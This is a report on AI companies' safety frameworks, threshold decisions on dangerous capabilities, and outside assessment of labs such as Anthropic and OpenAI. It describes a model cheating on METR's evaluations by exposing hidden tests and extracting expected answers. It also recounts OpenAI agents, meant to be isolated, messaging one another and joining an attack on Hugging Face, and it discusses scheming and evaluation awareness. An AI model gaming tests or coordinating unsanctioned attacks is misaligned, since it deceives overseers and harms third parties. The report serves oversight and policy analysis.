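# Strengthening AI Safety Frameworks: Third-Party Verification, Standard Reporting and Regulator Access to Evaluation Data

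## What safety frameworks are and how their threshold decisions can go wrong

A safety framework is an AI company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and for responding to given levels of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within months, according to Anthropic's post on the policy's latest rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, now call on developers to publish such frameworks.

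Most frameworks began as promises that a company would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of capability. Judging whether a model has reached that level is a threshold decision, and the company that built the model usually makes it. The company bases this decision on evaluation data (test tasks, transcripts, scores, settings, expert judgements and internal memos) that few outsiders see. A wrong decision can lead the company to release a dangerous model under light safeguards or to restrict a useful one unnecessarily.

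### What a framework contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1).** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2).** The model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence now keeps most groups from developing new weapons.
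- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely on the model heavily and give it enough access that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic later effects.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At CB-1, it plans what it calls ASL-3 protections: classifiers that screen requests and answers, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). At CB-2, it plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers. Its industry recommendation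 at CB-2 is stricter and would probably mean security at about the fourth level of a scale from the research institute RAND, enough to hold off well-funded attackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level unilaterally.

Anthropic's policy has no fixed list of tests. The company stopped naming its evaluations in advance in October 2024, saying that its best tests changed too often, and now asks its staff for a reasoned argument instead. It describes the tests in two kinds of model reports, which set out a model's evaluations, risks and safeguards. It publishes a system card with each major release and a Risk Report covering all deployed models every three to six months.

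Anthropic signs off its Risk Reports internally. Subject experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose the risk.

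Unless the trust requests it, outside review of a Risk Report is required only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has passed that threshold. If it wrongly judged that a model had not, it would also have no duty under this rule to let an outsider check that judgment.

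OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same parts under other names. Version 2, published in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A "High" model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model would create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during its development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. When OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on its legal obligations in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

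Companies also differ in whether they treat a threshold as reached when the evidence is unclear. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model, citing test results "in addition to expert assessments". Being unable to rule out a capability is a weaker finding than demonstrating it, so a framework that acts on the weaker finding will trigger sooner on the same evidence.

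### One decision, from test to sign-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model to date in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said this was "a much less clear" judgement than for earlier models and that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

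The CB-2 question is whether a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy a new weapon from end to end, without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. No laboratory can test this directly, so Anthropic assembled partial evidence.

Some of the evidence behind a threshold decision is ordinary measurement, where a second team with the same files would get much the same results. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied an unpublished task in which the model studies a set of RNA sequences with known scores, predicts the scores of others, and designs new sequences meant to score high. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic chose two human scores in advance for comparison, the 75th percentile and the best, and ran Mythos 5 eight times.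 The model's average beat the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and one run beat the best human design. In another Dyno task, the model had to predict which modified viral shells would assemble correctly, and it had the highest median score of any model tested under every condition.

Even here, Anthropic had to interpret the results. On one of two long virology tasks relevant to CB-1, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 level that Anthropic had set as notable and below its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps on the marking scheme, not to a real loss of ability. That explanation may well be right, but accepting it still meant deciding to set a score aside.

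The trials with people mix counting and opinion more thoroughly. Anthropic calls one of them its strongest single signal for CB-2. In that trial, six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The ranking suggests that the model removed the advantage of specialist knowledge, but it is based on only six teams, and there was no group working without AI to check the estimated time saving against. A separate trial gave contrary evidence. Five three-person teams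 used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

The rest of the decision was a judgment, with no formula for turning the evidence into a yes or a no. Anthropic listed the evidence for CB-2, which included the crop exercise, the viral-shell task, and the opinion of red-teamers (experts who probe a model for dangerous abilities) that the model was the strongest they had evaluated. It weighed this against the weaknesses it found most disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought new, and it went along with flawed plans even when it had spotted the flaws. Anthropic also considered, from outside the tests, that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks and that getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise. It acknowledged that it could not check in a laboratory whether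 the model's biological designs would work. The experts wrote up their findings, collected internal comments, and passed the file to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final determination.

Whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 mattered less for day-to-day safeguards than one might expect, since Anthropic put new biology classifiers on Fable 5 anyway and routed the blocked requests to an older model. It mattered more for security. Anthropic thought that a determined, sophisticated state attacker would have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights. A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have meant that Anthropic's security was well below the level it recommends for the industry at that threshold.

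Anthropic judged that the follow-up model, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision from outside, urged the company to build new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and conduct independent risk assessments.

### Validity and reliability

A threshold decision can fail in two ways, which need different fixes. The test or threshold may lack validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the risk its designers care about. Or the framework may lack reliability, meaning that competent people who apply it to the same evidence reach different decisions.

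A test can give reliable scores without measuring danger well, and the reverse is also possible. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. The score is reliable because anyone who marks the answers will get 0.56. But it may not tell us much about the danger, because answering questions about viruses is a small part of making a weapon. Anthropic itself describes the Dyno tasks as "necessary but insufficient" indicators.

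In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology that is mostly a problem of validity. Its models pass most tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Longer studies might settle the matter, but the one Anthropic supported in a working laboratory gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are released before such studies end. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can weaken validity further.

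Reliability is harder to judge from a single system card, which covers one decision by one company, but a case from the same month illustrates it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

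The problem was cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs, and it published the result under each counting rule.

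| Treatment of a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest estimate is more than twenty times the smallest, although the model's behaviour is identical in all three rows. A reasonable person could defend any of the rules. Counting a cheat as a failure respects the task as set, but it can understate ability because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the run left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. If a framework set its trigger at 40 hours, the model would be under it by the standard rule and over it by the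 other two.

A fixed rule, announced beforehand, would resolve that disagreement but would not make the numbers more valid, and METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR could reach this conclusion without a robust measurement only because its staff exercised judgement over evidence that came partly from the company under assessment.

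Anthropic has had similar trouble with research automation. By June 2026, its models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests, and the company no longer used those tests to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. It relied instead on its staff's experience of working with Mythos 5, an index of capability over time, and unpublished internal measures of research speed. Anthropic (2026) had already conceded in its policy change log in February that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

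### Following the rules and having good rules

An outsider can check whether a company did what its framework requires (a compliance review) or whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low (an adequacy review). A company can pass one review and fail the other.

In a review of its safety policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had run some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. It judged that these lapses had added minimal risk at most. A compliance reviewer would have caught all of them. But Anthropic's response included lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropping the numerical margin, which it said nobody yet knew how to estimate with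 confidence. Both changes made the policy easier to comply with. A compliance review cannot determine whether the policy is adequate, including whether six months is short enough or whether a company should train models whose safety margin it cannot estimate.

The current policy keeps the two apart. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check only whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The external review of Risk Reports is closer to an adequacy review, since the reviewer comments on the reasoning, the overall level of risk and the redactions. The policy requires this external review only in the narrow circumstances described above.

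Researchers outside the companies have tried to judge from the published text alone whether the frameworks are adequate. The most detailed attempt, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A hypothetical company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a stated figure for how much risk the company will accept.

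Low scores of this kind are good evidence that the documents omit things that engineers in other fields consider basic. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a company may do more or less than it writes down. A grader who has only the text cannot tell whether the tests were sound, whether staff followed the procedure, or whether the officer who signed off on Mythos 5 made the right decision. The grading criteria can also fairly be criticized for rewarding a stated risk tolerance, which is useful when somebody can estimate the risk. Anthropic's account of its own biology tests suggests that nobody can yet do so with much precision, so a company could raise its score by publishing a number that no evidence supports.

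### Companies can rewrite their own rules

A grade also goes out of date when the company changes the document. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the first removed the promise the policy was best known for.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Later versions kept this rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy or store a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 dropped the general duty, and the current text requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it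 has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, while Anthropic's own safeguards lag behind theirs. In other cases Anthropic may still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It also pointed out that, according to RAND, the strictest security level in RAND's scheme is not currently achievable. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it chose to say openly that it would not promise what it might be unable to do. Some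 of this is persuasive, and an openly weak commitment is better than a seemingly strong one with loose terms. But the conditions that now trigger a delay depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know. An outsider would therefore find it hard to show that the company had broken its commitment.

Smaller edits can matter as much, as a change to the CB-2 threshold shows. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. On 26 May Anthropic changed the test to whether a model could substitute for scarce experts, to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it reported that Mythos 5 could significantly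 help well-resourced attackers but did not substitute for most forms of world-class expertise.

The edit made the threshold harder to cross in one respect. It also made it easier in another, because the older wording required damage far worse than the pandemic, while the current wording requires only harm on the pandemic's scale. Mythos 5 might have fallen short of both versions, so the edit alone doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to let its model through. But the timing is awkward, because Anthropic made the change shortly before judging whether the model crossed the threshold. Readers also have no independent finding on how the model would have fared under the April text.

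The July revision made a similar change to the threshold for automated research. The April version compared the pace of AI progress with the pace expected without much help from AI. The current version also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate on record. Anthropic would no longer regard the threshold as crossed if AI tools did much of the work but overall progress only held steady. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

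In each case Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text with a list of differences. A compliance review would therefore find nothing wrong. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

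Several remedies are possible. Companies can invite assessors, meaning outside people or bodies, to examine their models or safety practices on agreed terms, as OpenAI did with METR. Governments could go further and require audits against a stated standard, perhaps graded by AI Assurance Level, a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit can support. They could also license private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to verify companies' safety measures. Common reporting formats would require companies to disclose choices such as how they score cheating, so that readers could compare model reports. Regulators could also obtain the evaluation data directly and judge a case like Mythos 5 without relying on the company's summary.

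## The case for outside assessment on terms agreed with the company

An AI company that wants an outside check on its safety claims can choose an assessor and agree with them on what they will see, whom they may question and what they may publish. At first these checks were usually short tests of a model around the time of its release. In October 2026 Anthropic went much further and gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements with four research organisations. Both companies were acting on promises their chief executives made in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

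### Why the companies prefer agreements to rules

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found with its automated research tests. A law written two years ago that listed those tests would now require companies to run tests that their strongest models pass easily. An agreement with the company can instead let the assessor choose the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which outside teams "apply their own methods".

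Companies will also show more to people they trust. Some of the best evidence about a model would help attackers or competitors, so no company would willingly publish it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic addresses this by giving a few outsiders deep access in return for evidence and reasoned conclusions that they can share with the public. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. This arrangement depends on assessors who can keep secrets, and a company has some reason to be careful about whom it lets in. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models.

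Defenders add that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. OpenAI told NPR in November that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it would share what it learned to help establish them. Working inside a company reveals problems that an outsider drafting a rule might miss, such as whether an assessor can publish what employees mention in conversation. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has agreed with OpenAI that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Assessors are also starting to write their own standards. Transluce, a research lab, promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

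The speed of change is a good reason to let assessors choose their tests, but a law could allow that and still require access, so it is a weak reason to keep access voluntary. The argument from trust, that companies will open up further without compulsion, is better, and companies have opened up since GPT-4 launched in 2023. But the largest step came after a serious incident and under heavy public pressure, so it is weak evidence of what companies would do without them.

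The US government has backed the voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that limited its auditor to a narrow question would not be breaking the law.

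OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found that claim plausible but thought the agreements fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If he is right on both counts, the accord requires less than the companies had already offered.

### From testing a finished model to examining how it was made

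Early assessors had limited access to the models they tested. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested a version of GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's caveat that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version of the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss. METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access.

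Access then widened unevenly. METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released a text-only form of it, according to the *GPT-4o system card*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving o3's assessors both early versions and the final candidates for release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR still complained that it had less time than for an earlier model, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Lack of time undermines reassuring results most, because a low score may only mean that the tester had to stop early. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests in more areas, including deception, long autonomous tasks, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work.

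Testing a finished model gives limited information about how it came to behave as it does, however much time the testers have. Apollo Research argues that such tests are insufficient for judging the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. A model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends. Apollo wants third parties to examine the training run as well, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The company holds almost all of this evidence, which is the main technical reason for placing assessors inside it.

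METR was meanwhile moving from testing models to checking companies' arguments about them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what was withheld from the public. They still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, so the same procedure would not have been reliable with a company that set out to mislead them.

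A later review, published by METR in May 2026, assessed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and because of how they were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

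This was an adequacy finding, and it shows that an assessor can criticise a company that has invited its review. But METR's check had limits. Anthropic's argument depended on internal tests and monitoring that the report only summarised, and METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers say they did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report.

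METR has also tried to assess several companies together. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out plans to regularly assess each company as a whole for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems, and to combine the assessments in a public report. METR meant to start from real-world effects, tests of the most capable models, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies. The first Frontier Risk Report appeared on 19 May 2026 and covered February and March. METR takes no payment for such work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and let it use their models for free.

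Assessing a whole company addresses a gap in testing models at release, since a model used internally can cause harm before anyone outside knows it exists. But the assessment depends on what the company discloses, and an assessor working under a voluntary agreement has no power to demand more.

### Six days at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face incident tested what outsiders can do after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

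Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out the review. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) There was far too much material for three people to read in that time. The reviewers wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that he lacked good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents were doing and why.

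The reviewers still established publicly how large the incident was and how the agents had worked together. Their findings about motives are weaker, because one missed or misread message could change them. More days on site would have let the reviewers check more of the AI agents' work by hand. But Greenblatt thought that good methods for overseeing groups of agents did not exist yet, and more time would not have solved that problem.

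On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His plan starts with embedded assessors, who work inside a company for a period with access to its systems and staff. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Negotiations over these promises were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. On 14 October, METR said it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more flexible.

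Anthropic now sorts its assessors into three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is the only assessor in the highest tier, which adds access like an employee's. The six METR staff in this role work apart from the rest of the organization, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

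OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. Besides METR, Apollo and Transluce, it chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The main published terms are these:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Six | Six | – | Approved by OpenAI | Interpretability researchers |
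| **Duration** | – | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| **Open to them** | Internal tools, on a par with Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data or legal advice, and model architecture only by exception | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
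| **Contact with employees** | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved staff; others only with OpenAI's knowledge | – | Approved researchers | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
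| **Publication** | No company veto; METR may dispute redactions publicly | Two reports; may explain the effect of redactions | – | Own report, with nothing on internal-only models | Some findings, as work proceeds |
| **Payment** | None | – | None | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | – |

Anthropic's terms are more generous, especially on sharing information. Its employees can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. METR can therefore follow up leads it did not know to ask about. The terms are weaker in biology, where the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 was uncertain. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio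 more access and freedom after this review.

The questions in OpenAI's agreements are well chosen. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To assess the first claim, Apollo will get training data, intermediate models and records of what OpenAI changed during training. This is close to the assessment of a training run that Apollo had argued for.

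Transluce will study whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task). This is a direct check of the evaluations' validity, which an outsider could hardly make without seeing the tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and will set its own priorities within that run.

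Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct undesired behaviour, and their main audience is OpenAI's own staff. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but people who help fix a model are not well placed to judge it independently.

None of the four agreements includes a compliance review of OpenAI's safety framework, and the first phase largely leaves out the threshold decision. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

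### Altman's pledge and the dismissed researchers

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics said that the November agreements did not provide it, and Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's statement carries more weight than most of the outside commentary because Transluce had negotiated the terms itself and had little to gain from belittling them.

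Much of the criticism concerned contact with employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots".

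OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of its agreement with METR was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal, which called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had written in October that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called the agreed scope extremely narrow, though he considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

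OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers made the argument more bitter. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. OpenAI had apparently dismissed them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi took no position on whether this was justified. All three said the November terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He wrote that "nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given that Altman had already promised much more.

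The three have an obvious grievance, but Balesni was also describing negotiations he had seen. Whoever was right about the dismissals, an OpenAI employee who notices a problem now knows that colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders, and that OpenAI will find out early about any unapproved conversation with Apollo. Some employees will keep quiet, and the assessors will have no way of knowing what they missed.

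OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use an existing process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that it had developed its procedures with the assessors' input, to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

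Some of these protections are real. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take complaints directly to that committee. A company determined to hide problems would probably not have agreed to all of this.

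OpenAI's point about missing standards explains why its four agreements differ. It is a less convincing reason for falling short of the pledge, because METR had already described the access it wanted and Anthropic had granted something close to it a month earlier. The November agreements are only a first phase, so OpenAI may yet do what Altman promised, but they don't oblige it to.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

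The most important result of voluntary access so far is METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR received data on training and computing power, saw scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It put the possible range at 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

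Anthropic's published material on its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's equivalent calculation gave 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) because METR had access to unreleased models and included them. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported. Finding this required access to the private version. OpenAI's terms would stop Transluce from publishing any result about an internal-only model, so a similar finding there might reach only the board committee.

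METR cautioned that the index behind its 1.9 figure may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

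Readers cannot check most of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

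His argument seems reasonable, because a report meant to warn about acceleration should not add to it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was merely valuable to competitors.

McCandlish also said that this project began before the embedded assessments and is separate from them. The October terms allow redaction only in narrow categories fixed in advance, so METR's embedded team may be able to publish more, depending on what the categories cover. Anthropic has cited details about training and computing power as examples of information too sensitive to publish, and METR used those kinds of evidence in this study.

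The report bears on Anthropic's automated-research threshold, which a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The evidence leaves room for disagreement because METR's central estimate is close to a doubling but its range extends well below that, and a different baseline could move the result above or below a doubling.

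McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy, which leaves the company to make that judgment.

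## The case for mandatory audits against a stated standard

Anthropic can largely decide whether an outsider checks its judgement, who the outsider is, and when they do the work. Supporters of mandatory audits argue that a company with these choices can avoid the most important question. Such an audit ends in a formal opinion on whether the company meets a stated standard. If the law fixed the standard and the date, a company could no longer choose an easier question.

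OpenAI's November agreements show the problem: all four assessors could report good news without anyone having checked a decision to release a model.

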